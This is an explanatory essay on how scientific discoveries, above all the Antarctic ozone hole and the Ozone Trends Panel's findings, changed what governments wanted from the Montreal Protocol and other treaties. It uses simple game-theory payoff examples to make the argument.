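# How scientific discoveries changed what governments wanted from nuclear, ozone and climate agreements

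## How can a scientific finding change what a government wants from a treaty?

Some treaties are meant to keep governments from doing things they would otherwise do, such as emitting carbon dioxide, manufacturing a profitable chemical or adding warheads to an arsenal. Since the 1970s, scientists have supplied much of the case for such agreements. Chemists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators) could destroy the ozone layer, which screens the earth from ultraviolet light. Atmospheric scientists calculated that smoke from a nuclear war might chill the planet, and successive international panels concluded that greenhouse gases were warming it. Governments agreed to binding limits within a few years of some of these findings but negotiated for decades over others. This record matters now to people who want states to limit the development of artificial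 intelligence, because they too are counting on evidence to help persuade governments.

What governments want from a treaty matters because nobody can make them comply. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treated the lack of a third-party enforcer as the essential feature of environmental treaties. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, notes that a wronged state can take an offender to the International Court of Justice, but the court cannot compel the offender to defend itself or accept a punishment. A treaty therefore generally holds only while its members prefer keeping it to breaking it. A scientific finding, meaning a specific published result rather than the wider body of evidence, can improve or damage a treaty's prospects by changing that preference.

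### Treaties in two stages

Negotiators often expect evidence to arrive late and plan for it. They begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and asks little of its members so that as many countries as possible will join. Binding limits come later in a protocol, a further treaty under the convention. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) led to the Montreal Protocol (1987), which required deep cuts in CFCs. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) led to the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrialised countries. The terms "convention" and "protocol" have no significance in treaty law, according to a note for negotiators under the UNFCCC.

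*Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (Gehring, 2007) describes conventions with later protocols as a way to tighten obligations as knowledge of a problem grows and workable remedies emerge. The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution had eight protocols by the time he wrote. Gehring also explains that negotiations usually run by consensus, which means that a text passes unless a state objects, so an indifferent state counts as agreeing. New evidence therefore only has to weaken a government's opposition enough that it no longer objects. One weakness is that a government can join the convention but stay out of the protocol, as the United States did with Kyoto.

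### Two states and one choice

A government's payoff from an outcome is what the outcome is worth to it, counting all gains and losses as that government sees them. Its payoff ranking is the order in which it prefers the possible outcomes. Restraint means doing what the treaty requires.

Suppose two states of equal size each choose between restraint and carrying on as before. Restraint costs a state 4 (the unit could be billions of dollars) and benefits each of the two states, including the one that restrains itself, by an amount *b*. Let *b* be 3. If both states restrain themselves, each gains 3 from its own restraint and 3 from the other's and pays 4, which leaves 2. If only one does, it gains 3 and pays 4, ending at −1, while the other gains 3 and pays nothing. If neither does, both get 0.

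Each state can reason that, whatever the other does, its own restraint gains it 3 and loses it 4, so it is better off without restraint. If both reason this way, both carry on and end at 0, when joint restraint would have given each of them 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each gain by confessing, though both would do better if both kept quiet. Signing a treaty does not by itself solve the problem, because each state still gains as much by carrying on as it did before.

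Where does *b* come from? Suppose that each state's pollution has a 0.25 chance of doing harm worth 12 to each of them, and that restraint removes the chance. Then *b* is 0.25 × 12, or 3. A new study raises the probability to 0.3, and *b* becomes 3.6. Another puts it at 0.5, and *b* becomes 6. The payoffs to one state then run like this:

| Value of *b* | Both restrain | Only the other restrains | Neither restrains | Only this state restrains |
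|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

At 3.6, every state is more worried than before but still ranks the outcomes in the same order. At 6, the order changes. Each state is now better off showing restraint whatever the other does, so the dilemma no longer exists.

A government's preferences change at two thresholds, *b* = 2 and *b* = 4. Below 2, even joint restraint leaves governments worse off, so none has a reason to want the treaty. Between 2 and 4, governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Above 4, a state benefits from restraint even if it acts alone. If harm is fixed at 12, the thresholds correspond to probabilities of about 0.17 and 0.33. A study that raised the probability estimate from 0.18 to 0.32 would nearly double the expected harm without changing how a government ranks its options, while a later study that raised it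 from 0.32 to 0.34 would change the ranking. Evidence changes what a government wants when it moves the estimate across a threshold, so a small revision can matter more than a large one.

Even between these lines, the strength of the evidence affects how hard a treaty is to hold together. At *b* = 3, a state gains 1 by abandoning restraint while its partner keeps to it; at 3.6, it gains only 0.4. A trade penalty worth 0.5 would keep the state in the treaty at 3.6 but not at 3. So a finding that doesn't change a state's ranking of outcomes may still make a weak enforcement clause sufficient, provided the treaty contains one.

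Sunstein (2007) reproduces a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate of what the Montreal Protocol was worth to the United States. The country would gain 1,352 billion dollars net (in 1985 dollars) if it made the cuts alone and 3,554 billion if the other parties joined, at a cost of 21 billion either way. By this estimate, the cuts were worth making even without a treaty. The treaty was still valuable because American action alone would have reduced ozone loss in 2100 only from 50 to 49 per cent. For Kyoto, some of the most influential analyses found that the United States would lose on balance even if every party complied. In the terms of the example, the US government saw itself above the upper line on ozone and below the lower one on climate, and Sunstein concludes that neither treaty presented it with a simple prisoner's dilemma.

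The ozone figures should be treated with caution. They depend on a projection of skin cancer deaths to the year 2165 and on a low discount rate, which gives heavy weight to people not yet born. Sunstein also concedes that the agency may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. He replies that governments act on perceived costs and benefits, and that no systematic analysis from the late 1980s reached the opposite conclusion.

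### When restraint works only if both restrain

So far, each state's restraint has done some good by itself. But some harms set in abruptly once pollution passes a threshold, and either state alone may be able to push the total over it. Suppose restraint still costs 4, joint restraint spares each state a loss of 6, and restraint by only one state achieves nothing. If both states restrain themselves, each gets 2, as in the dilemma above. If only one does so, it loses 4. A state that keeps polluting gets 0 whatever the other does.

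The gain from cooperating is the same as before, but neither state is now tempted to desert, because a state that deserts suffers the harm itself. This is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to restrain itself if the other does and fears only being alone in doing so. Game theorists also call it the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states restrain themselves and one where neither does, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other. A state that thinks the other will restrain itself with probability *q* expects 6*q* − 4 from restraint and 0 from carrying on, so it should choose restraint when *q* exceeds two thirds. If a new finding doubled the harm to 12, that threshold would fall to one third.

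Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, relates the games by swapping outcomes in a government's ranking. Swapping its two favourite outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, so that it prefers joint restraint to benefiting from the other's restraint without restraining itself, produces the assurance game. If its two least favourite outcomes are swapped as well, restraint becomes the best choice whatever the other does. In the example without a threshold, both swaps happen together, at *b* = 4, because the value of a state's own restraint does not depend on what the other state does. With a threshold, the first swap can happen without the second. A finding about the shape of the harm can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which a finding about its size alone cannot do.

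Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, models this for many countries. If they know where the threshold lies, and the loss from crossing it vastly exceeds the cost of avoiding it, then "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe" and a treaty only has to coordinate them. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies normally brings back the prisoner's dilemma. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, are more hopeful. From the 144 two-player, two-choice games with strictly ranked outcomes, they selected the 25 that could plausibly describe climate talks. They argued that anyone who reads the science as showing an existential risk should see the talks as an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

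More alarming evidence does not always help, however. Suppose that one state's restraint is enough to avert the loss of 6 for both. The state that carries on gets 6, the one that restrains itself gets 2, and if neither restrains itself, both get 0. Each state would now restrain itself if the other did not, but would prefer that the other did it. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the drivers who race at each other to see who will swerve. The CORE Econ textbook's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes climate talks between China and the United States both as Chicken and as a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in whether mutual inaction is a state's worst outcome, as in Chicken, or its second worst.

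### What a finding can alter

Researchers can change these numbers in several ways. The most familiar is by revising the size of the harm, as when crop losses or deaths from a disease turn out to be higher than earlier estimates. They can also revise the probability, as in the example.

A finding can also show what caused an observed change, which is called attribution. This matters because restricting an activity brings no benefit if that activity was not to blame. If a government puts the chance of serious harm at 0.5, the chance that the pollution in question is responsible at 0.5, and the size of the harm at 12, then *b* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 12, which is 3. Proof of the cause doubles *b* to 6, even though the estimated size and likelihood of the harm have not changed. Firms that would bear the cost of a treaty seem to understand this. In the 1970s a senior executive of DuPont, the largest maker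 of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone was "purely speculative", which challenged the cause without disputing the harm.

A government cares mainly about harm to its own people, so a finding can also change what it wants from a treaty by showing that a danger it expected to fall on other countries threatens its own territory.

Discoveries can also change the cost of restraint, though engineers do this more often than climatologists. If a substitute cuts the cost from 4 to 2.5, then at *b* = 3 each state gains from restraint even if it acts alone, without anyone changing their beliefs about the danger. Where the cost stays too high for some states, others can offer a side payment of money or technology that leaves the joining state better off. DeCanio and Fremstad point out that a negotiator can learn from a ranking that a payment is needed, but not how large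 it must be.

Finally, a finding can change what a government expects the other side to do. In the prisoner's dilemma these expectations make no difference, because carrying on is best whatever the other does. In the assurance game, a government's best choice depends on them. A scientific assessment, an organised review in which many experts tell governments what is known and how certain it is, may help here even when it contains nothing new, since each government can see that its rivals have received the same account. Sunstein credits the talks that led to Montreal with spreading information of this kind, about the costs of substitutes as well as the risk. A better method of detecting cheating could also change these expectations.

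### Telling whether the finding did the work

This account treats a government as a single calculating person, which it is not. DeCanio and Fremstad make this assumption openly, while Sunstein concedes that nations are aggregations of people and that interest groups can pull them away from the result of a cost-benefit analysis. When Sunstein repeated the comparison in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), the lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that it played down real differences between the two problems and relied on a method he did not think reliable. One possible reply is that payoffs, as defined here, include political costs. But if an analyst infers a government's ranking from its decision, that ranking cannot then explain the decision. Claiming that a finding changed a ranking therefore requires evidence from outside the decision.

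The first test is whether the government changed its position after officials learned of the result, which may have been well before publication. But a change that follows a finding can have other causes. In 1983 the United States began pressing other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols, nine years after a paper by the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina raised the alarm. The evidence as American delegates read it had, if anything, weakened, since in 1982 they had indicated that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 had they known what they knew by then. The EPA had a new head, however, and Sunstein cautiously suggests that this had something to do with the change. The United States also already had a ban at home, so its new position cost it little or nothing. A government can evidently change its position without changing how it ranks the possible outcomes.

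A published finding reaches every government, so it cannot by itself explain why one acted and another did not. After Rowland and Molina's paper, the United States banned most CFC aerosols and the European Community refused to. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to the producer Imperial Chemical Industries. If governments respond to the harm a finding reveals, the states most exposed to that harm should change their positions most. Where the changes instead follow the cost of acting, the finding is at most part of the explanation.

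Negotiators' statements are more useful as evidence when they had little to gain by making them, because governments can publicly cite science for decisions they made for other reasons. Internal memoranda and cost studies are better evidence, and so are awkward admissions like the one of 1982. Memoirs need care because people who took part in a success tend to remember that their arguments worked. Much of the ozone story comes from a book by Richard Benedick, who negotiated for the United States.

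A government may also change its position because of a new minister, an election, public pressure or a cheaper substitute, and these causes deserve the same scrutiny as the finding. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol, but the obvious alternative explanation for a change in position is the progress American firms had made with substitutes by 1986, which made restraint cheaper. That progress was itself partly an effect of earlier science, because the firms had begun looking for substitutes in response to public concern and regulation that research in the 1970s had set off.

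Nobody can observe what would have happened without the finding, but one can estimate it by extending the earlier trend or by looking at a similar problem where no such finding came. The United States had restricted CFCs seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, so some American support for controls did not depend on it. Several countries cut their emissions before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and Sunstein says it is unclear how many of those cuts would have come without the prospect of a binding obligation. Often one can establish only that a finding brought an agreement forward by some years or turned a proposed freeze into a cut.

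## Did the Antarctic ozone hole produce the Montreal Protocol?

The diplomacy that led to the Montreal Protocol began before the discovery of the ozone hole was published in May 1985, so what the hole could have changed depends on what governments had already settled. Many accounts treat the hole as the treaty's cause. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, Britain's public research funder, says that the discovery "led directly" to the treaty. The dates are consistent with this, since governments signed the treaty in September 1987.

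### From hypothesis to convention, 1974–85

The hypothesis came in two parts. In 1973, while studying rocket exhaust, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere, the layer of air where most ozone lies, could set off a chain reaction that destroyed ozone for decades. This caused little alarm at the time because scientists thought the stratosphere held hardly any free chlorine. The following year Rowland and Molina identified CFCs as a source. CFCs do not break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until radiation splits them and frees their chlorine. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) stressed how long this remained a theory. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes, and at existing emissions the models did not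 predict a global loss for at least another twenty years.

In August 1977 Congress allowed the EPA to regulate, without waiting for proof, any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health. The agency then banned CFC propellants from non-essential aerosols, products that Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, values at 3 billion dollars. World CFC emissions levelled off for a few years, then rose again because manufacturers also used CFCs for many other purposes. The European Community overtook the United States as the leading CFC producer.

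By 1983 the United States had joined Canada, the Nordic countries and a few others in the Toronto group, which wanted international controls. The Community, Japan and the Soviet Union did not want them. In March 1985, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, 28 countries met in Vienna and agreed to monitor CFCs and share information on them. The Vienna Convention contained no controls, which disappointed many people, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* by IISD, a think tank that follows environmental negotiations. But the delegates also asked the UN Environment Programme to hold workshops and reopen talks on a protocol, aiming to finish within two years. Governments therefore had a mandate and a target date for the next treaty two months before the British paper appeared.

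### What the British measured

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s with a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground instrument that measures the ozone overhead by how much ultraviolet light gets through. In the late 1970s Jonathan Shanklin, a physicist at the Survey, was working through a backlog of readings. To reassure visitors at an open day that Concorde and spray cans had not harmed the ozone layer, he compared that year's values with those from a decade earlier, expecting them to match. The newer values were lower, and later readings confirmed the decline.

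Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin published the result in *Nature* in May 1985. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was about two thirds as thick as in earlier decades; Benedick, who compares it with the 1960s, puts the loss at about 40 per cent. In October 1983 it had dropped below 200 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone two millimetres thick, for the first time. The loss occurred in September and October, and the layer recovered later in the spring. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, ozone had also been falling each spring over Faraday, another British station.

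The models had not predicted the ozone hole. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that scientists had expected total ozone to change by about 1 per cent a decade, too little to detect for at least ten years.

Farman and his colleagues could not prove what caused the ozone loss. They plotted ozone against the rising concentration of CFCs and suggested that chlorine did unusual damage in the extreme cold of the polar air. But a match between two trends is weak evidence, and in late 1985 other scientists could still argue that ozone-poor air was rising from below or that the solar cycle was responsible. A government could accept all the British measurements and still doubt that giving up CFCs would bring the ozone back.

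### What NASA knew

NASA had measured ozone over Antarctica from orbit since 1970, and with better instruments on its Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978, but it was not the first to report the loss. According to a well-known story, which Benedick repeated to the Senate, satellite computers were programmed to reject any reading far below what the models allowed, to spare scientists a flood of data. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt had told the story himself, but when he looked for a reference, he found that the story left out the important part, as he explains in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017).

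The processing software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units as doubtful but did not delete it. Before 1983 nobody had observed a value under 200, and the calibration did not reach that low. When the ozone team at NASA's Goddard centre processed the October 1983 data in the summer of 1984, they noticed that the number of flags had risen sharply. They first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life, and looked for a ground station to check it against. The only Antarctic station with current public data was at the South Pole, where the instrument had given about 300 units, a normal figure. That figure was wrong because somebody had read the wrong channels, but the South Pole group did not report the error until 1986. South Pole readings from October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the Goddard team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following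 August.

Bhartia and McPeters belonged to that team and have its reputation to defend. Farman complained in a recorded interview that NASA had been flagging about 70 per cent of its October data without anyone looking. The abstract, which Schmidt has since posted, supports the team on the main point, because the team submitted it five months before the *Nature* paper came out.

Poor communication delayed the news more than the software did. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values, but his letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there told Goddard. Shigeru Chubachi reported unusually low ozone over Japan's Syowa station at a conference in 1984, but hardly anyone noticed. By the end of that year, three national groups had seen signs of the loss but had not combined their results.

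The Goddard team showed its first map in Prague in August 1985, establishing that the loss covered a continent. Rowland saw the map at a meeting in Salzburg later that month and passed a borrowed copy to the *New York Times*. The newspaper printed it on 7 November with an article that introduced the public to the word "hole". The word exaggerated the loss, since some ozone always remained, but NASA's maps used a few strongly contrasting shades, and later vivid colours, that made the thinning look like a hole.

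### The talks of 1986 and 1987

Before formal talks opened in December 1986, governments had received the same three-volume assessment of the wider evidence. About 150 scientists from several countries had spent more than a year on it under Robert Watson, a British atmospheric chemist at NASA. In *Interview with Robert Watson*, Watson told the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2015) that people came to believe ozone policy needed a single international assessment because opponents had found the earlier national ones easy to dispute. The new volumes contained colour maps of the Antarctic loss, but their passages on the "ozone hole" linked it to a volcanic eruption and El Niño. The case against CFCs still rested on models of the whole atmosphere.

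In November 1986 the State Department told American negotiators to seek a freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals and then deep reductions, with elimination as the eventual aim. According to Militello, the suggested stages were cuts of 20, 50 and 90 per cent. Officials had already dropped the idea of an immediate worldwide ban because they expected most countries to refuse it.

Much of the argument that followed was about trade. Robert Reinstein, the alternate chief American negotiator at Montreal, described it in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. The European Community wanted to limit only production. It exported about 40 per cent of what it made, so as the limit tightened it could have kept supplying its own customers by cutting exports, leaving other countries short. The United States wanted to limit consumption, meaning production plus imports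 minus exports. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission decided that the treaty would have to control both. Neither was authorized to propose this, so they persuaded a Swedish delegate to do it.

The protocol that delegates concluded on 16 September 1987 covered five CFCs and three halons, bromine compounds used mainly in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to freeze their production and consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels, then halve them in steps by the end of the 1990s. (Reinstein misremembers the halving deadline as 1992, and UKRI mentions only the freeze.) The protocol required only a freeze for halons. Developing countries could delay these controls for ten years if their use per head stayed low, and members could not trade the chemicals with non-members.

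EARTH Magazine reports that 46 countries signed the protocol on 16 September, but other accounts give 24. The text stayed open for signature for a year after the conference, so 24 countries probably signed at Montreal and the others signed later.

### Did the hole count?

Benedick, the chief American negotiator, says that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and could have had natural causes. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, found that all the records of the negotiations, including the scientific advice, were consistent with the claim that negotiators had left the hole out of their deliberations. Decisive proof of the hole's cause also came too late to influence them. A large expedition was measuring gases over Antarctica while the delegates met in Montreal, and its scientists announced their results on 30 September,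 two weeks after the signing.

Militello calls the effect of the British paper on the talks negligible, but gives no argument for this. Bhartia and McPeters are more convincing, because they helped to make the first map of the hole and had good reason to claim credit for the treaty, yet they write that the discovery arguably did not influence the signing directly. They think it helped afterwards, when the public and policymakers had to accept what the signatories had agreed.

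The hole's absence from the records is weaker evidence against its influence than it seems, because American officials left it out on purpose. If they had built their case on Antarctica and research had then traced the loss to winds or the sun, their opponents could have discredited the rest of the case too. Officials with that worry would have left the hole out however much it alarmed them. Benedick also has a reason to prefer an account in which the hole mattered little. He argued before the Senate that governments had acted on an unproven theory to prevent a future harm, and the more the hole influenced them, the less foresight they had shown.

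Delegates could hardly avoid the ozone hole outside the official papers. One remembered Watson showing pictures of it in presentations early in the negotiations. The same delegate said they had decided not to use the information, but compared this to a judge ordering a jury to disregard something it has heard: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain." Watson told Grundmann that the hole's size and yearly return had made an impression on negotiators, especially those from the European Community. Reinstein calls the discovery one of the big events affecting the talks, so the two senior Americans at Montreal remember its importance differently.

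The public also learned about the hole. *Nova*, an American television series, broadcast a film about it on 24 February 1987, during the second round of talks, and Channel 4 showed the film in Britain on 3 September. The link to CFCs was still not formally proven when the protocol was signed, but it was less in doubt than in 1985. On 30 July an American team wrote in *Nature* that their observations left "little doubt" that chlorine played a direct part, and on 6 September the *Observer* reported that the hole was man-made.

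Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, explains how the hole might have influenced delegates who had agreed to ignore it. She argues that a state's interests depend partly on how its officials understand a problem, and that "knowledge brokers", who translate science for policymakers, shape that understanding. She thinks the hole gave the talks "a sense of crisis". On this reading, even the lack of an explanation for the hole helped the case for controls. The models had failed to predict ozone loss over a whole continent, so they might have missed something else too, and delegates could treat that uncertainty as a reason to act early.

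That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly people's recollections of the pictures after the hole had become famous. Press coverage at the time was much lighter than for the Chernobyl disaster or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *New Scientist* argued for a strict treaty throughout these two years without printing a single image of the hole. Debora MacKenzie, who reviewed the *Nova* film for the magazine, regretted the emphasis on Antarctica because the loss there might have nothing to do with CFCs and the worldwide danger was better understood.

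### Which governments changed position?

The maps may have made delegates more worried without changing what their governments wanted. The clearest case is the United States, which had pressed for controls since 1983. By the EPA's figures, the cuts were worth making even if no other country made them, so the ozone hole had no opposing preference to reverse. In 1987, opponents of the treaty inside the administration tried to overturn the American position and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Benedick credits the position's survival to the ridicule that followed, from Congress, the press and others, and to a personal decision by President Reagan, without mentioning Antarctica.

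Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that science played a large role that did not depend on the hole. From more than thirty-five interviews, he concluded that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with shared beliefs about the problem, had influenced both the timing and the strictness of controls. Its members persuaded individuals and gained influence over the channels through which governments made decisions. Most important, he argues, they influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation that every other government and firm faced. But scholars count Benedick and the head of the EPA among the members, which makes it hard to tell how far scientists persuaded officials and how far officials who already wanted controls used the scientists.

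Britain's response is evidence that the discovery alone did not produce the protocol. British scientists discovered the hole, yet their government went on opposing strong controls. According to Benedick, it even stopped funding the team's Antarctic work in 1985, and American chemical manufacturers replaced the money in the hope of settling the question one way or the other. Benedick infers that the British decision was politically motivated, but the government's continued opposition is not in doubt.

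The European Community as a whole did change its position, from wanting to control only production to accepting limits on consumption as well and a 50 percent cut. Watson's memory of its delegates makes the pictures a possible reason, but other causes fit the timing at least as well. A committee of the past, present and future chairs of the Community's environment ministers drew up its positions. Haas notes that this committee could support stricter controls once Britain was no longer on it, although Britain could still block them in the full body. In May 1987 Benedick told Senator John Chafee that Chafee's bills on CFCs had helped in the talks. American firms were also ahead with substitutes, and Reinstein thought that the dispute had become partly a trade contest between them and Imperial Chemical Industries. The hole may still have influenced European governments, but nobody has separated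 such an effect from these other causes.

### Would the treaty have come five to ten years later?

UKRI quotes an estimate that the Protocol would have come five to ten years later without the British discovery. The estimate comes from Deloitte's *A report on the economic and social impact of selected NERC-funded research* (2015), commissioned by the Natural Environment Research Council, which funds the Antarctic Survey. Deloitte asked the Survey how long the hole might have gone unnoticed without its work. The Survey, allowing for Japanese and American monitoring, suggested five to ten years. Deloitte then assumed that the treaty would have been delayed by the same amount. It did not study the negotiations to see whether this was likely, and it states that it did not validate the evidence it received.

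The Survey's answer is hard to reconcile with what NASA already had. Without the *Nature* paper, the Goddard team would still have shown its map in Prague three months later. Scientists might have paid the map less attention, as happened with Chubachi's data, and NASA did not publish a full article on the satellite trend until August 1986. But even then the delay would have been fifteen months at most, and the hole would still have been in print before formal talks opened in December 1986. Schmidt judges that somebody would have reported the hole soon enough, with similar effects on the negotiations.

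In its second step, Deloitte assumes that the treaty depended on the discovery of the hole, but the Vienna resolution had already set a two-year target for an agreement, and the talks finished about six months after that deadline. The target did not guarantee agreement, and the same governments had just failed to agree on controls at Vienna. If nobody had known about the Antarctic loss until after September 1987, the talks might have stalled again. It seems likelier that governments would have signed a weaker treaty at about the same time, perhaps a freeze or the 20 per cent cut that the Americans had listed as a first stage. This is also a guess, and it depends on how much weight one gives to a few participants' memories of Watson's pictures.

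## Why was the ozone treaty tightened so fast after 1987?

In September 1987 industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In June 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in November 1992 they brought that deadline forward to 1996. In those five years scientists found that the damage was worse than negotiators had assumed, and firms found that CFCs were easier to replace than they had claimed. The treaty also had an unusually quick procedure for changing its limits.

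### What the aircraft and the Trends Panel found

While delegates met in Montreal, scientists flying over Antarctica wanted to measure chlorine monoxide, which forms when a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone. On 16 September, the day the delegates concluded the protocol, a research aircraft flew from Chile into the ozone hole. As ozone fell sharply, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level, according to C&EN (1988), the American Chemical Society's magazine. Air rising from below could have explained the low ozone, but not so much of a compound that forms when chlorine destroys ozone.

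Clouds form in the stratosphere in the cold polar winter, and reactions on their particles convert chlorine from inert compounds into forms that attack ozone when sunlight returns in September. *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a review from WMO, the UN's weather agency, estimated that reactive chlorine and bromine explained 60 to 100 per cent of the rapid ozone loss in September 1987. The models that guided the Montreal talks had left out these reactions, so real losses could well exceed the forecasts.

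Proof of the cause did not change policy at once. Some American lawmakers called for new negotiations in November 1987, but the EPA kept working on rules for the original 50 per cent cut and issued them in August 1988. Hoffman and Wells, in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*, note that the EPA, like the negotiators before it, had set aside early signs that ozone was thinning worldwide.

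NASA and four other agencies had set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 to check those signs. Under Robert Watson, more than 100 scientists reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data instead of summarising published papers, as Watson explains in his *Introduction* to their report. Satellite researchers had claimed that the world was losing about 1 per cent of its ozone a year. The panel rejected this figure because the researchers had misjudged how fast a part of their instruments was degrading in orbit.

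The ground instruments showed a smaller but more certain loss. After allowing for the solar cycle and a natural oscillation in tropical winds, the panel found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent from 1969 to 1986. In winter the loss was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, while most models had predicted 0.8 to 2.0. The panel said only that CFCs and other gases might explain the northern decline "wholly, or in part". Three groups later reanalysed the same data with different statistical methods and got similar winter losses.

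The panel's announcement on 15 March 1988 had far more effect than the earlier claims, even though it should have reassured anyone who had believed the satellite figures. The panel's analysis was the first to show a statistically significant decline in ozone outside Antarctica, and the affected band included most of the United States and Europe. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, cited the panel when he said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Protocol (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

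### Why halving emissions could not close the hole

The UN Environment Programme made the fullest case for a stricter treaty in its *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), prepared that July for governments reviewing the Protocol. The report stated that measured winter ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 3 to 5 per cent from 1969 to 1988, and that known natural processes could not account for the loss.

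The argument for a complete phase-out depended on the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere. The ozone hole had appeared in the late 1970s, when chlorine reached about 1.5 to 2 parts per billion, and by 1989 chlorine had risen to about 3. The hole would presumably close only when chlorine fell below the level at which it had appeared, provided the weather over Antarctica stayed much the same. But even if every country obeyed the original Montreal Protocol, chlorine would at least double during the next century.

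A 50 per cent cut in emissions does not halve the chlorine in the air because CFCs last for many decades. Each year's emissions add to most of what earlier years left behind, so chlorine keeps rising as long as emissions exceed the small amount that nature removes. Other chlorine compounds outside the treaty were increasing too. WMO's scientists calculated where different policies would lead by 2060:

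| Policy | Chlorine in 2060 (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| Freeze the treaty's CFCs and halons at 1985 levels | 9.2 |
| Halve them by 2000 | 7.2 |
| Cut them by 95 per cent by 2000 | 5.4 |
| Cut them by 95 per cent, freeze two solvents in the air, and replace no CFCs with HCFC-22 | 3.6 |
| End all of these chemicals by 2000 | 1.9 |

The 1987 treaty did not cover the solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. HCFC-22 is an HCFC, a type of CFC substitute that mostly breaks down in the lower atmosphere and so carries much less chlorine to the ozone layer. Only the last policy brought chlorine back to about the level at which the ozone hole had begun.

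A complete phase-out was needed to close the Antarctic ozone hole. Elsewhere, the models suggested that a 95 per cent cut would leave tropical ozone almost unchanged and reduce ozone at middle latitudes by 2 to 4 per cent. Governments could have settled for that, but UNEP argued against it, partly because ozone-poor air might spread from Antarctica to other latitudes, and partly because researchers had found the same chemistry in the Arctic, though no comparable loss.

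The threshold also made widespread participation more important. UNEP warned that almost any failure to comply would "effectively eliminate the possibility" of getting chlorine below its 1989 level. This made the problem more like an assurance game, since one country's limits on emissions could help close the hole only if nearly all the others limited theirs too. Each further year of CFC emissions at the existing rate would also add about five years to the time before chlorine fell below 2 parts per billion.

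The same synthesis also lowered the expected cost of restraint. UNEP's technology experts thought it feasible to cut the five CFCs covered by the treaty by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000, and its economists expected the first half of the reduction to cost little or nothing overall. The economists said the benefits of protecting the ozone layer were "undoubtedly much greater" than the costs, though they thought it difficult, if not impossible, to put a monetary value on those benefits. In the terms of the earlier example, governments were learning at the same time that *b* was higher and that restraint would cost less, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the tightening.

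### Why did DuPont change its mind?

DuPont reversed its position more quickly than any government. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports that on 22 February 1988 three senators challenged the company to keep its 1970s promise to stop making CFCs if they proved a threat to health. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the promise on 4 March but declined to act on it. A Greenpeace case study, *Du Pont*, quotes him as writing that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Trends Panel announced its findings on 15 March. On 24 March DuPont called for a complete phase-out of the most damaging CFCs but set no date.

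DuPont attributed its decision to the scientific evidence. Heckert called the panel's report "important new information", and the timing supports him. The proof that chlorine caused the Antarctic hole had been public for five months when he refused the senators, so that finding had not been enough to persuade him. The panel's report added that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern countries where most of the world's CFCs were used.

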